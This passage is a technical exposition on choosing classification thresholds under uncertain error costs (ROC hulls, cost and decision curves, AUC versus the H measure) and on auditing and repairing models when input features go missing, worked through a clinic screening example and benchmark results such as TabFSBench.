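$$m=\frac{P(\text{healthy})\,C_{FP}}{P(\text{ill})\,C_{FN}}$$

All points on a line with this slope have the same cost, and lines nearer the top left corner have lower costs. The best threshold is at the point where a line with this slope, moved from that corner towards the curve, first touches it.

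At equal costs, the clinic's slope is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The curve has a slope of 24 up to its first point and 2.6 just after it, so a line of slope 4 touches it at (0.03, 0.72). At a cost ratio of 10, the slope is 0.4 and the line touches at (0.10, 0.90). The thresholds of 0.5 and 1/11 gave the same decisions.

The method is more useful when there are several models to compare. When all of them are plotted on one chart, the *convex hull* is the boundary that a string would form if stretched over the top of the points from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Provost and Fawcett prove that for any costs and class proportions, one of the hull's corners has the lowest expected cost, so any point below the hull can be discarded. For example, test 1 alone gives the point (0.30, 0.80), which is well below the full model's hull, so if fees don't matter, no cost ratio makes test 1 alone the better choice.

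The clinic can also use points along the straight parts of the hull by choosing at random between the thresholds at either end. Suppose it can follow up only 200 of every 1,000 people. The + + group has 168 people, and adding the whole − + group would bring the total to 260. The clinic can follow up all 168 and a random 32 of the other 92, and should find about 157 of the 200 ill people.

If the costs are known only roughly, they give a range of slopes instead of one. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, negatives are five times as common as positives, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a missed case costs $200 to $250. The slope is then between 0.2 and 0.5. The same model was best over that whole range, so only its threshold still had to be adjusted. With slopes from 0.5 to 3, any of three models could have been best. Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping every model that reaches the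 hull and choosing among them when the costs become known. Together, these models do at least as well as the best single model under any conditions, but only to the extent that the measured rates hold on new cases.

### Cost curves and decision curves

A ROC chart has no costs on its axes, so it doesn't show how much a poor choice would lose. Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed *cost curves* to show this directly. The horizontal axis combines class proportions and error costs in one number,

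$$z=\frac{P(\text{ill})\,C_{FN}}{P(\text{ill})\,C_{FN}+P(\text{healthy})\,C_{FP}}$$

and the vertical axis is the expected cost as a fraction of what it would cost to get every case wrong. Each threshold becomes a straight line, which starts at its false positive rate on the left and ends at its false negative rate on the right.

In the clinic, the line for the old threshold of 0.5 rises from 0.03 to 0.28, while the line for the threshold of 1/11 stays level at 0.10. They cross at $z=0.28$, which is a cost ratio of 1.6. With equal costs, the clinic is at $z=0.2$, where the old threshold's line is slightly lower (0.08 against 0.10). With a cost ratio of 10, it is at $z=0.71$, where the old threshold's line is at 0.21. The old threshold therefore loses much more where it is worse than it gains where it is better, which is hard to see on a ROC chart.

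The cost curve follows the lowest line at each value of $z$. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, explain that each point of a ROC chart corresponds to a line here, and the convex hull corresponds to the cost curve. They also warn that the curve is optimistic, because users achieve its losses only if they find the best threshold every time. A *Brier curve* instead shows the loss when the user applies the threshold formula to the model's actual scores, and the gap between the two curves is the extra loss from poor calibration. For the version of the clinic's model that scored the − + group at 0.08, the gap at a cost ratio of 10 is 0.11, the difference between 0.21 and 0.10.

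Medical researchers more often use *decision curves*, which Andrew Vickers and colleagues developed. These plot a model's *net benefit* against the threshold $p^*$:

$$NB=\text{true positives}-\text{false positives}\times\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

Both counts are shares of everyone tested. At a threshold of 1/11, ten false positives cancel out one true positive, so the clinic's net benefit is 0.18 − 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.172. Treating everyone would give 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12, and treating nobody gives 0. Compared with treating everyone, using the model is therefore equivalent to finding 52 more ill people per 1,000 tested, with no extra false positives. A ROC curve doesn't show this comparison, and a model with a good ROC curve can do worse than treating everyone or nobody if its scores are miscalibrated. The miscalibrated version of the clinic's model has a net benefit of only 0.142.

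A decision curve applies to one class proportion, so the clinic would have to redraw it if an outbreak changed that proportion. With a cost curve, the clinic would only have to read the same curve at a different point on the axis. None of the three charts includes the price of the tests. To account for that, people plot acquisition cost against error cost.

### What a single number assumes about future costs

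Most people compare models by a single number instead of a chart. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, show that several of these numbers amount to an average cost over a range of future contexts, given a rule for setting the threshold in each context. They describe a context by its *cost proportion*, $c=C_{FN}/(C_{FN}+C_{FP})$, which is 0.5 for equal costs and 0.91 for a cost ratio of 10. They scale the two costs to add up to 2.

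Three metrics illustrate this. The *error rate* is 1 minus the accuracy. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. The *AUC* is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The full model's AUC is 0.945. The last column of the table gives its average cost when every cost proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

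| Metric | Rule for setting the threshold | Average cost in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | always 0.5 | 0.080 |
| Brier score | the threshold formula | 0.061 |
| AUC | call a share $c$ of all cases positive | 0.191 |

When error costs are equal, the error rate is the classifier's cost. If the threshold never moves, the error rate is also the average cost over any distribution of cost proportions with a mean of 0.5. If the clinic learns the costs in time to adjust its threshold, its average cost falls from 0.080 to 0.061.

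The rule behind AUC resembles a screening programme that decides in advance how many people to follow up. It suits the clinic badly because, at a cost ratio of 10, it classifies 91% of people as positive when only 20% are ill, giving a cost of 0.72 in the clinic's own units instead of 0.28. Averaged over all contexts, its cost is 0.191, barely below the 0.2 for classifying nobody as positive.

Assuming that all cost proportions are equally likely puts half the weight on contexts where a false alarm costs more than a missed case, and only 9% on contexts where a missed case costs more than 10 times as much as a false alarm. If the clinic is sure that a missed case is worse, half of the contexts its Brier score averages over will never occur.

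Because the metrics assume different threshold rules, they can disagree about which model is better. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a naive Bayes model with a decision tree:

| Threshold rule | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Threshold formula | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Share $c$ called positive | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model has the better AUC (0.791 against 0.671) and the worse Brier score. It ranks the cases well, but its scores are poor probabilities, so it achieves the lowest cost in the table, 0.188, with the one rule that ignores the scores' actual values. That isn't a good reason to adopt the rule, because recalibration keeps the ranking, and a perfectly recalibrated naive Bayes model with the threshold formula would have a cost no higher than 0.188 on the same data.

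### The dispute over AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that AUC is incoherent as a measure of misclassification cost. He considers a user who always picks the best threshold for the costs at hand, and averages that user's cost over the possible cost ratios. With one particular set of weights on the ratios, the average comes to

$$2\,P(\text{ill})\,P(\text{healthy})\,(1-AUC)$$

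so ranking models by AUC is the same as ranking them by this average. Hand's objection is that the weights depend on the model's own scores.

For each group of patients, there is a cost ratio at which calling the group positive has the same cost as calling it negative. AUC weights that ratio by the group's share of all patients. The clinic's example is small enough to list these weights. The table compares the full model with the simpler one, which uses only the number of positive tests and so can't tell the − + group from the + − group.

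| Cost ratio | Weight for the full model | Weight for the counting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 17% | 17% |
| 1.6 | 9% | 0 |
| 5.2 | 0 | 32% |
| 13.5 | 23% | 0 |
| 126 | 51% | 51% |

The harm of a missed case depends on the illness, not on which model the clinic is evaluating. Hand compares weighting costs differently for each model to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling whoever has the larger number taller. The weights are also strange in themselves, since half the weight in the full model's AUC falls on a cost ratio of 126.

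Hand's alternative, the *H measure*, averages the same lowest achievable cost, but with weights that don't depend on the model. He rejects equal weights for all cost proportions because they treat extreme values as just as likely as moderate ones. His default is a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetric hump that peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at both ends. He admits this choice is somewhat arbitrary, and he advises anyone who knows more about the costs to use their own distribution and report the default alongside it. The software that Anagnostopoulos and Hand later wrote for the measure has a different default, designed for data in which one class is rare, and lets users set their own.

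Flach and colleagues accept Hand's derivation but not his conclusion, because the conclusion depends on the user always choosing the best threshold. If the user instead uses the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, whatever the costs are, and all cost proportions are equally likely, the expected cost falls linearly as AUC rises. Neither assumption depends on the model. They add that the H measure is closely related to the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve, but uses a different weighting.

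This reply makes AUC coherent, but only by assuming that people set thresholds in a way nobody who knew the costs would choose. In the clinic, random thresholds have an average cost of 0.358, which is worse than calling nobody positive. The later rule of calling a share $c$ positive lowers this by exactly 1/6, to the 0.191 in the earlier table. AUC remains a sound measure of how well a model ranks cases. But for someone who will set the threshold from the costs, it averages over the wrong decisions or the wrong contexts, depending on which side's interpretation they prefer.

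### Averaging over a plausible range

Flores and colleagues also want a single number, but one that covers only the contexts a user might meet. They note that people who use decision curves have avoided taking the area under them, which leaves no overall way to rank two models whose curves cross. Flores and colleagues instead fix the cost ratio and average the net benefit over a limited range of class proportions, correcting the scores for each proportion. The limits of the range come from experts or earlier data.

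The average gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds of illness, because the frequency of a disease can vary by orders of magnitude. If the frequency lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. Flores and colleagues prove that the result is a modified *log score*, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. The ordinary log score covers every possible class proportion, which is too wide a range to be clinically useful. The modified version clips the model's scores at limits set by the chosen range. Once a patient's score is high enough to classify her as positive at every class proportion in the range, a higher score can't change any decision, so it adds nothing to the modified log score.

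Suppose the clinic has a cost ratio of 10 and expects between 10% and 30% of people to be ill. With this weighting, its average cost is 0.263 if it corrects the scores for each class proportion and 0.268 if it never corrects them. The correction saves much more at 30% alone, where it lowers the cost from 0.37 to 0.319, but it changes no decisions until about 25% of people are ill. The clinic could therefore reasonably wait for signs of an outbreak before correcting the scores.

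Flores and colleagues applied the method to predictions of death in intensive care, using the public part of a large US dataset. The model had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. Averaging accuracy over a range of death rates let them split the difference between the groups into discrimination and calibration, measured in the same units. The model separated survivors from non-survivors better among African American patients, but it was badly calibrated for them and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. AUC measures only discrimination. The comparison between groups is tentative because only about 10% of the patients were African American and only about 10% of all patients died. The method still needs a fixed cost ratio. An extension handles uncertain costs, but its formulas are hard to compute and interpret, and Flores and colleagues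 point out that the meaning of "uniform uncertainty" changes with how the costs are scaled.

### Two possible cost ratios

The effect of scaling is easiest to see with two contexts. Suppose the clinic's cost ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 10, and a false positive costs 1 in both cases. A threshold of 0.5 costs 0.080 per person in the first case and 0.584 in the second, an average of 0.332. A threshold of 1/11 costs 0.100 and 0.28, an average of 0.19. If the clinic learned the ratio before making its decisions, it could use the better threshold in each case, and the average cost would be 0.18. Learning the ratio would therefore reduce the average cost by only 0.01 per person, provided the clinic would otherwise use the threshold of 1/11.

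Expected cost is a weighted sum of the two error costs, so when those costs are uncertain, the best threshold is found by putting their averages into the usual formula. The average cost of a false negative is 5.5, which gives a threshold of 1/6.5 ≈ 0.154. This threshold produces the same decisions as a threshold of 1/11.

But a ratio of 10 could also arise because false alarms have become less harmful, rather than because missed cases have become more harmful. The table shows how this difference affects the averages, first with both ratios equally likely and then with an 80% chance that the ratio is 1.

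| What is the same in both contexts | 50% chance of ratio 1: threshold 0.5 | 50% chance of ratio 1: threshold 1/11 | 80% chance of ratio 1: threshold 0.5 | 80% chance of ratio 1: threshold 1/11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false positive costs 1 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.181 | 0.136 |
| The two costs add up to 2 | 0.093 | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.090 |
| A false negative costs 1 | 0.069 | 0.064 | 0.076 | 0.086 |

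With equal chances, the lower threshold is always better, though its advantage shrinks from 43% to 8%. With an 80% chance of equal costs, which threshold is better depends on the scale. Scaling the costs doesn't affect decisions within a single context, but it determines how much each context counts in an average. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of one context with error costs of 10 and 1 and another with costs of 5 and 50. The ratios are inverses of each other, but the second context should count five times as much. They also observe that costs tend to be larger where one class is very rare. Anyone who averages over contexts should therefore record both costs in real units for each context, not just their ratio.

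### When the estimate of the costs is wrong

The clinic might instead receive a definite cost ratio that turns out to be wrong. Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach (2019) studied this situation in *Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain*. In their spam-filter example, the designers believe that blocking a good message costs $0.28 and letting spam through costs $0.04. The filter should then let through a message with an 80% chance of being spam, because the expected cost is $0.032, compared with $0.056 for blocking it. If the true costs are $0.21 and $0.07, the expected cost is $0.056 for letting the message through and $0.042 for blocking it, so the filter makes the wrong decision even though its probability was right.

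To test how much such mistakes matter, they used 26 public datasets and 12 types of model, including two simple baselines. They split each dataset in half for training and testing ten times, which produced 3,120 models. For each true cost proportion, they drew estimates from a Beta distribution that peaked at the true value, with seven levels of certainty from exact knowledge to pure noise. They gave each threshold rule only the estimate, but calculated the loss using the true costs.

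With exact knowledge, the threshold formula and thresholds tuned on the training data did about equally well overall, and labeling a share $c$ of cases positive usually did worst. Tuning was better for naive Bayes, with an average loss of 0.145 against 0.183 for the formula, as the model's poor calibration would suggest. The formula was better for decision trees without pruning, at 0.142 against 0.159. The best thresholds in hindsight would have given these trees a loss of 0.119, so tuning had fitted the training data too closely. A convex hull drawn from a small sample can overfit in the same way.

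Slight uncertainty did little harm, and the models that were best with exact costs were usually still among the best. When the estimates were pure noise, a support vector machine that output only 0 or 1 became the best type of model, although it had been the second-worst under the formula. Its decisions were the same for every estimate, so a wrong estimate couldn't affect them. Ferri and colleagues conclude that under extreme uncertainty it may be better to turn probabilities into 0s and 1s.

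The same is true for the clinic. If it followed cost estimates that were pure noise, its average loss on the scale of the metrics table would double from 0.061 to 0.123, while keeping the threshold at 0.5 would give a loss of only 0.080. This is a reason to ignore a worthless estimate, but not to discard the scores. The rules in the experiment treated every estimate as exact, and Ferri and colleagues leave a rule that allows for uncertainty to future work. Someone who knows roughly how unreliable an estimate is can do better by using the average of the costs that are plausible given that estimate. This moves the threshold part of the way toward the one the estimate implies, and keeps the probabilities for when better information arrives. The simulated errors were also centred on the true costs. If everyone at a clinic underestimates the harm of a missed case, averaging their estimates won't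 correct the threshold.

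## Measuring what is lost when features go missing

Suppose the machine for test 2 breaks down, and the clinic has to keep screening people with a model trained on both test results. Many models can't run with a missing input, so the software around them fills in a value, such as the feature's average or most common value in the training data, which is called *imputation*. The model then runs without an error and produces scores that look normal. To find out whether those scores are still good, someone has to hide the feature in cases where the true class is known.

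### The masking audit

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect labelled cases that the model did not train on and that have a value for every feature.
2. Hide the features that will be missing in use.
3. Run the model exactly as it will run in use, with the same imputation and the same threshold, and calculate the average cost of its decisions.
4. Calculate the same cost for three alternatives: the full model with nothing hidden, a model retrained without the missing features, and the best constant prediction, which puts everyone in the same class.

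The retrained model's cost is an estimate of the lowest cost that the remaining features allow. If the old model has a higher cost than the constant prediction, which uses no features, the clinic would do better to switch the old model off.

Let $L_{\text{unadapted}}$ be the cost of the old model with the features hidden. The total loss then splits in two:

$$L_{\text{unadapted}}-L_{\text{full}}=(L_{\text{retrained}}-L_{\text{full}})+(L_{\text{unadapted}}-L_{\text{retrained}})$$

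The gap between the full model and the retrained one is the value of the missing information, which no adjustment can recover. Any further loss from using the unadapted model instead of the retrained one is avoidable, because both have the same features available.

The split between avoidable loss and lost information depends on the quality of the retrained model. If that model learned from too few records, its loss will be higher than it should be, and some avoidable loss will be counted as lost information. The model also needs calibrated scores and a threshold that matches the error costs, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of a badly chosen threshold.

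### The clinic without test 2

The most common result on test 2 is negative, which 74% of people get. If the software fills in "negative" for everyone, a person who is positive on test 1 gets the + − group's score of 0.069, and a person who is negative on test 1 gets 0.008. Both scores are below 1/11, the threshold for a cost ratio of 10, so the clinic calls everyone healthy and misses all 200 ill people in every 1,000.

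The correct probabilities without test 2 are quite different. Of 1,000 people, 400 are positive on test 1 and 160 of those are ill, which gives a probability of 0.4. Of the other 600, 40 are ill, which gives 0.067. The best rule is therefore to follow test 1, at a cost of 0.24 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.64. (The costs below again exclude the fee for test 2.)

| Rule | Cost at a ratio of 10 | Cost at equal costs |
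|---|---|---|
| Full model, both tests | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Best rule without test 2 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Best constant prediction | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Full model, test 2 filled in as negative | 2.00 | 0.20 |

At a cost ratio of 10, losing test 2 raises the clinic's cost by 1.72. Of this increase, 0.36 comes from the lost information and 1.36 from the filled-in value. The model with the filled-in value also does far worse than calling everyone ill.

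At equal costs, the fault doesn't show. The correct probability of 0.4 is still below the threshold of 0.5, so the best rule without test 2 calls everyone healthy, just as the filled-in model does. Someone who audited the model by accuracy would see it fall from 92% to 80%, find that retraining didn't help, and conclude that the broken machine explained the whole drop. AUC would mislead them in the same way, falling from 0.945 to 0.75 for both the filled-in model and the best rule without test 2, because the filled-in model still ranks people by their test 1 result. Its scores are in the right order but much too low, and an auditor would only notice this by using the real costs or checking calibration.

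The damage also depends on the type of model. If the records code test 2 as 0 or 1, its average is 0.26. A decision tree that splits at 0.5 treats 0.26 as a negative result, so the cost is again 2.00. A logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature, can give the same scores as the tree when both results are present, so no test on complete data could have distinguished the two models. But with 0.26 filled in, it gives people who are positive on test 1 a score of 0.19, which is above 1/11, and the cost is 0.64. This lower cost is partly luck, because 0.19 is less than half the true probability. At a cost ratio of 3, the logistic regression would also classify everyone as healthy, at a cost of 0.60 when the best rule costs 0.36.

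### Choosing what to hide

Features often go missing together, so the audit should hide them together. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that lose features after training, gives an example from heart-disease records. A patient who never had an electrocardiogram lacks two features, and one who skipped the exercise stress test lacks two others. Hiding one column at a time would miss the combined effect of losing both columns in a pair, since each may partly make up for the loss of the other.

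A test that removes a feature also has to remove anything calculated from it, because a real clinic missing the original value could not calculate the others. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues used automated tools to create extra features for the heart-disease data, then removed the original eleven. The accuracy of CatBoost, a widely used tree-based model, fell from 0.879 to 0.464 without the extra features, but only to 0.83 with them. Roughly half of these patients have heart disease, so a model with no information about them could not be right 83% of the time. The extra features must still have contained information from the removed ones.

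The audit also needs enough labelled cases, and a high cost ratio raises the number needed because a few ill people account for most of the cost. With 1,000 cases, the clinic's estimate of its information loss would be 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.07. With 200 cases, the standard error would be 0.16, barely small enough to distinguish the loss from zero. Both standard errors assume that the clinic compares the two models on the same people.

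A feature's importance to the old model can be a badly wrong estimate of the information lost without it, though looking it up takes less work than retraining. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) describes a test on software that detects attacks on internet-connected devices. XGBoost, another tree-based model, gave high importance to a feature called Number. After retraining on the same five million records without that feature, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real, fell by only 0.000023. The remaining 38 features evidently contained nearly everything that Number had contributed, so almost no information was lost. However, the original model still relied on Number and might have failed badly if the value had gone blank.

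Retraining a classifier without certain features doesn't require a new data pipeline. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which uses retraining to test rankings of feature importance, replaces the chosen features with their training averages in both the training and test data, then trains a new model from scratch. Each replaced column has the same value in every row and so carries no information, which has the same effect as deleting the column.

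### TabFSBench

Cheng and colleagues applied the hiding step to 12 public datasets and tested 24 models. Four datasets involved choosing between two classes, four involved choosing among more than two, and four involved predicting a number. They ranged from 150 iris flowers with four features to 83,733 cases with 54. The models included three kinds of boosted trees (which add up the predictions of many small decision trees), 18 neural networks and three language models that read each row as text.

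Cheng and colleagues trained every model on complete data, then removed features from the test data in four ways: one at a time, starting with the least relevant, starting with the most relevant, and at random. They measured relevance by a feature's correlation with the value to be predicted. For random removal, they averaged over up to 10,000 combinations of features at each level. For every model, they filled the gaps with the training average for numbers and the most common value for categories.

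The table gives results for the two-class problems. A loss of 10% means accuracy fell by a tenth of its original value, for instance from 0.80 to 0.72.

| Model | Rank with all features | Loss, 20% removed | Loss, 40% removed | Loss, 80% removed | Rank, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1 | 16.1% | 27.1% | 32.9% | 24 |
| CatBoost | 2 | 3.5% | 10.5% | 23.8% | 4 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 7.6% | 21.8% | 32.8% | 23 |
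| LightGBM | 5 | 6.5% | 19.2% | 31.0% | 21 |
| TabPFN | 7 | 4.8% | 11.8% | 23.5% | 13 |
| SAINT | 8 | 1.6% | 4.2% | 14.2% | 1 |
| UniPredict | 15 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 2 |
| NODE | 22 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 20 |

XGBoost and LightGBM, two of the most popular models for this kind of data, fell from near the top to near the bottom. CatBoost, which also uses boosted trees, declined much less. UniPredict, a language model trained on many different tables, had one of the smallest losses, but not on problems with more than two classes, where it lost 13.5% with only 20% of the features removed.

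Performance fell more when the missing features were more relevant. Across all the datasets, the correlation between the performance loss and the summed correlations of the removed features was 0.74. The sum therefore gives a rough way to guess which missing features will reduce performance most before running an audit, but the 0.74 overstates how well this works. Each dataset contributes a series of points with more and more features removed, and both quantities tend to rise along the series, so part of the correlation reflects only the number of features removed. The sum can also overstate the loss when two columns record the same measurement, because losing one of them removes no information but still adds its full correlation to the sum.

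### How far to trust the rankings

A model may lose little performance when features are removed because it performed poorly with all of them. NODE lost only 3.1%, but it ranked 22nd of the 24 models before the removal and 20th after it. The German credit data, one of the 12 datasets, has a more extreme case. Five of the neural networks, including SAINT, had an accuracy of exactly 0.695, which didn't change whichever of the 20 features Cheng and colleagues removed. About 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks, so these networks were almost certainly giving every applicant the same answer, regardless of the features. XGBoost did use the features, and its accuracy fell from 0.750 to 0.645 without the most relevant one, which is worse than giving every applicant the same answer.

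In problems that involve predicting a number, removing 40% of the features increased CatBoost's typical error by 64%, but increased that of TabTransformer, a neural network, by only 0.2%. CatBoost was still the most accurate of the 20 models that could do these tasks, and TabTransformer was 18th. Someone choosing a model should therefore compare how well the models perform with features missing, not the percentage of performance they lose.

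Boosted trees have their own ways of handling missing values. XGBoost, for example, sends a case with a missing value down a default branch. In a side comparison, these methods usually did slightly worse than TabFSBench's approach of filling the gaps with averages for every model. With 40% of the features missing, XGBoost had an accuracy of 0.709 with its own method and 0.747 with averages, and CatBoost had 0.763 and 0.775. This is probably because a tree can only learn where to send missing values from examples in its training data, and here there were none. So using averages for every model probably isn't unfair to trees trained on complete data, but the results shouldn't be applied to trees trained on data with realistic gaps, or to better treatments of missing values.

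The losses also depend heavily on how much the features overlap. In an additional test on a dataset with 118 features, XGBoost's accuracy fell only from 0.974 to 0.972 when 40% of them were missing. TabLLM, a language model that had lost only 4.2% at this level on the main two-class problems, fell from 0.959 to 0.856. With 80% missing, its accuracy was 0.506, below the roughly 0.71 it would have scored by always predicting the more common class. A model's reputation for robustness or its benchmark rank is therefore no substitute for an audit on the user's own data.

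Most of the published figures measure the total loss. Cheng and colleagues trained some models directly on data without the removed features, and these consistently outperformed the unadapted ones, so at least part of the loss was avoidable. The percentages in the table don't show how much, and they measure accuracy, which would not have revealed the fault in the clinic's model.

### Newer models

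TabPFN is one of a group of models pretrained on huge numbers of tables. Given labelled examples and new cases, they predict the labels of the new cases without further training. These models have changed quickly. According to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the original TabPFN was meant for up to 1,000 rows and 100 features, and version 2.5 for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) already includes TabPFN-3 among its reference models. The TabPFN row in the table above is therefore weak evidence about current versions.

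In *Data Language Models*, Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026) tested some newer models on 15 datasets. They kept the training data complete and hid individual values at random in the test data. The table gives the average AUC. Schema-1 is their own company's model, and it accepts missing values directly.

| Values hidden | XGBoost, averages filled in | TabPFN-2.5 | Schema-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.942 |
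| 30% | 0.845 | 0.887 | 0.921 |
| 70% | 0.642 | 0.754 | 0.882 |

TabPFN-2.5 lost less than XGBoost at every level, and Schema-1 lost even less. These results are averages over random gaps, but a clinic whose machine has broken down needs to know how much is lost without the test that machine runs.

In *End-to-End Compression for Tabular Foundation Models*, Zabërgja, Kamel and colleagues (2026) ran TabFSBench's one-at-a-time feature removal test on a model that compresses its labelled examples to save computing time. Even with the examples compressed to 1% as many rows, the model did not rank significantly below the uncompressed version. Compression therefore doesn't seem to make such models more sensitive to missing features, but the ranks don't show how much performance either version lost.

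A different experiment comes close to isolating the avoidable part of the loss. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) used six datasets that link gut bacteria to diseases such as diabetes and cirrhosis. They identified the species most useful for prediction and changed only the others, and only in the cases to be predicted. Any large loss should therefore come mainly from a mismatch with the labelled examples. They compared four pretrained models with XGBoost and with random forests, which average many decision trees.

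Removing up to half of the species usually had a mild effect. The worst case was TabDPT, one of the pretrained models, whose AUC fell by 13 percentage points on data about inflammatory bowel disease. On the same data, up to about 55% of the predictions changed class, which an average score can hide. The smaller class had only 25 cases, so these figures are uncertain, and the useful information may have been spread over many species. An audit can also find that removing features helps. On one diabetes dataset, the random forest gained 7.4 points on average and XGBoost 5.9, probably because they had fitted noise in the removed columns.

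Filling in zeros did far more harm than removing species. The data contain many zeros because most species are absent from most samples. When Perciballi and colleagues replaced zeros with values that the same species had in other samples, TabDPT lost up to 32 points, even though the most useful species were left unchanged. XGBoost and the random forest lost much less, the reverse of what one might expect of trees from TabFSBench. Each filled-in value was plausible, but the samples as a whole no longer resembled the labelled examples. This test is harsher than filling in values that are truly missing, because some of the zeros were real absences. Still, it shows that imputed values can look reasonable and harm the predictions, so their effect on the predictions needs to be measured.

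### Removing a feature from a live system

Companies also remove features deliberately, to save the cost of collecting them. *FORTE* (2026) reports that engineers working on recommender systems usually retrain the model without the feature, test it on past data, and then run an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. The results on past data and on live users can differ because features interact, the data drift, or someone updates the model in the meantime. A masking audit also uses past data, so its results may differ from live results for the same reasons. Anyone who can run a small live trial should do so before relying on the audit.

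If the model keeps learning while in use, the loss also depends on how quickly features are removed. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) compares two ways of removing 50 features from a production system that trains continuously. Setting them all to zero at once lowered online performance by 0.83% during the changeover, while fading them out gradually lowered it by 0.37%. After the abrupt removal, the model needed another 7 to 10 billion training examples to recover. Much of the extra loss was probably avoidable, since the model could eventually learn to do without the features. But the comparison slightly favors fading, because the faded features were still partly available while the engineers measured the loss.

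## Predicting without the missing features

When the clinic lost test 2, the cost per person rose by 1.72, of which 1.36 was avoidable and came from the value that its software filled in. Several methods can avoid some or all of that 1.36. The clinic's options depend on what it still has besides the old model. Some methods need complete patient records, with or without diagnoses, and others need the labelled training data.

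### Filling in a value

A more careful choice than the average or most common value is *predictive value imputation*, which estimates the missing value from the case's other features:

1. Using complete records, train a model that predicts the missing feature from the others.
2. Use this model to fill the gap in each new case.
3. Run the old classifier on the completed case.

The records don't need labels. The method works well when the other features almost determine the missing one, but it doesn't help in the clinic. Of the people who are positive on test 1, 42% would also be positive on test 2, compared with 15% of those who are negative on test 1. The most likely test 2 result is therefore negative for both groups, and the cost stays at 2.00. *Surrogate splits*, which some decision-tree programs use to replace a missing feature with the one that best predicts it, wouldn't help either,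 because test 1 predicts test 2 less accurately than always guessing "negative" does.

That guess is right for 74% of people, and no other way of guessing test 2 from test 1 is right more often. Filling in "positive" for everyone would be right for only 26%, but it would give scores of 0.86 and 0.39. The clinic would then call everyone ill, at a cost of 0.80, which is less than half the cost of using the more accurate guess. The old model treats a filled-in value as a real measurement, so a guessed "negative" lowers the score as much as a real negative would.

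Some models accept a value between 0 and 1 for a missing test result. The clinic could give its logistic regression the average test 2 result for people with the same test 1 result, which is 0.42 for those positive on test 1 and 0.15 for those negative. The scores are then 0.32 and 0.015, and the cost at a ratio of 10 is 0.64, the lowest possible without test 2. But the score for people negative on test 1 should be 0.067, and this error changes the decision at a cost ratio of 20, where the threshold is about 0.048. The model would send those people home, at a cost of 1.04, when the best policy is to call everyone ill, at a cost of 0.80.

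*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) shows the same error in a simpler setting. Suppose a feature $x$ is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and the average outcome for each $x$ is $x^2$. When $x$ is missing, the best prediction is the average of $x^2$, which is 1/3. Filling in the average of $x$, which is 1/2, gives a prediction of 1/4 instead. Replacing a missing feature with its average is safe only if the prediction is a linear function of that feature.

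Sometimes a missing feature has no true value to estimate. *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey in which someone skips the question about smoking, which leaves "cigarettes per day" undefined.

Methods for filling gaps have improved a great deal, and several new ones are neural networks that can fill gaps in tables they have never seen:

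- Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, trained such networks on about 1.2 million synthetic tables each. They tested them on 42 real datasets with 11 patterns of missing values, and the versions built for particular patterns outperformed 14 established methods on those patterns.
- The developers of *LimiX* (2025) hid 5% of the values in their test data, and their model recovered them more accurately than earlier methods.
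- *TabMosaic* (2026) includes a test closer to the clinic's situation, with one, two or four whole columns hidden in every new case. Its model had the lowest error in every setting. Relative to filling in averages or most common values, that error rose from 0.62 to 0.84 as the share of hidden values grew from 10% to 70%.

In all three cases the developers tested their own models and measured how close the filled-in values were to the true ones. The clinic's example shows that this measure can be a poor guide to the cost of the resulting decisions. *Imputation for prediction: beware of diminishing returns* (2024) compares the accuracy of imputation with the accuracy of the predictions that follow.

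### Averaging over the possible values

Instead of choosing one value, the clinic can run the old model on every possible value and average the scores, giving more weight to likelier values. C4.5, a decision-tree program that Ross Quinlan published in 1993, does this inside the tree:

1. When a case reaches a split on a missing feature, send a fraction of it down each branch. The fraction is the share of training records at that split that took the branch.
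2. If a later split also needs a missing feature, divide the fractions again.
3. At the end of each path, look up the share of training records that were positive.
4. Average these shares, weighted by the fractions.

Test 2 is the more informative test, so C4.5 would normally put it at the top of the clinic's tree. Of all training records, 26% took the positive branch there, and the scores are

$$\text{test 1 positive: } 0.26\times0.857+0.74\times0.069\approx0.27$$

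$$\text{test 1 negative: } 0.26\times0.391+0.74\times0.008\approx0.11$$

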